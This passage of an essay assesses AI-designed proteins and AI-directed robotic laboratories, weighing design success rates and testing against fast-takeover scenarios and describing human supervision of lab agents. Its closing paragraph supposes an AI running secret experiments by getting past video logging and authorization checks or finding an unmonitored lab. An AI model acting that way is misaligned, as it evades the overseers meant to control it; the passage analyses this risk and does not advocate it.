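The results also show why testing still matters. Suppose a molecular machine needs ten new proteins, and each design has a 27% chance of working. If the AI designs one version of each protein, the chance that all ten work is about 1 in 490,000. Raising the success rate to 49% improves that to about 1 in 1,250. But if a laboratory tests 30 versions of each protein at the original 27%, the chance of finding a working version of all ten is about 99.9%. This assumes that designs fail independently, which they don't, since all the designs for MBP failed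 together. Even so, one cheap round of testing helps far more than a large improvement in design.

Binding to a target is also much easier than what Yudkowsky's chain requires, since those proteins would have to fit together, move in the right order and follow instructions. Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on whether its proteins do anything useful once they bind.

### Laboratories directed by AI

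Robotic laboratories could make each round of experiments faster and reduce the human labour it requires. The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot, reads the results and changes its next designs. In one series of tests, the AI identified a molecule as an improvement, but control experiments showed that the molecule didn't really recognize its target. The AI then changed its design rules and got better results in the next round. Without the controls, it would have kept basing its designs on the mistake. Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the designs, check the plans and watch the robot.

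*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) gives a rough measure of how many tests good judgement can save. An AI agent helped search for the best chemical conditions for making a dye. In a simulated replay of the data, it measured the best conditions on about its seventh test, compared with an average of 14.5 for random choice. That is about half as many tests, but this was a small search, where random choice already works fairly well.

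| Project | What the AI did | Who or what did the physical work | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's proteins | Every design decision, once people had chosen the targets | Two contract laboratories | One round |
| GPT-6.2's small proteins | Proposed the shapes; specialized models did the rest | Onava | One round |
| Google's laboratory agent | Designed, planned and revised | A robot, with people supervising | At least two rounds |
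| Dye conditions | Chose measurements and interpreted them | An automated instrument, within limits set by people | About seven measurements in the replay |

Other laboratories are automating more of the work. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University coordinated more than 20 types of instrument to carry out over 11,000 steps of biological experiments. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that chooses questions about yeast, proposes experiments and learns from the results. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) reports that an AI at the University of Toronto built a digital model of a laboratory and then completed real chemistry experiments.

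People bought the instruments these systems use and still keep them working. The headline of Sisson's (2026) Scientific American article describes this arrangement: *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. Fixing a robot from bed suggests that some repairs need only a computer, and an AI could presumably learn to do those.

Automation could also make secret experiments easier, because fewer people would see them. The designers of these laboratories have other reasons to monitor the AI, since its mistakes can ruin samples or break a machine. Google's system records video and logs every movement, and Aspuru-Guzik's requires authorization before the agent changes anything physical. To run secret experiments, an AI would have to get past such checks or find a laboratory without them.
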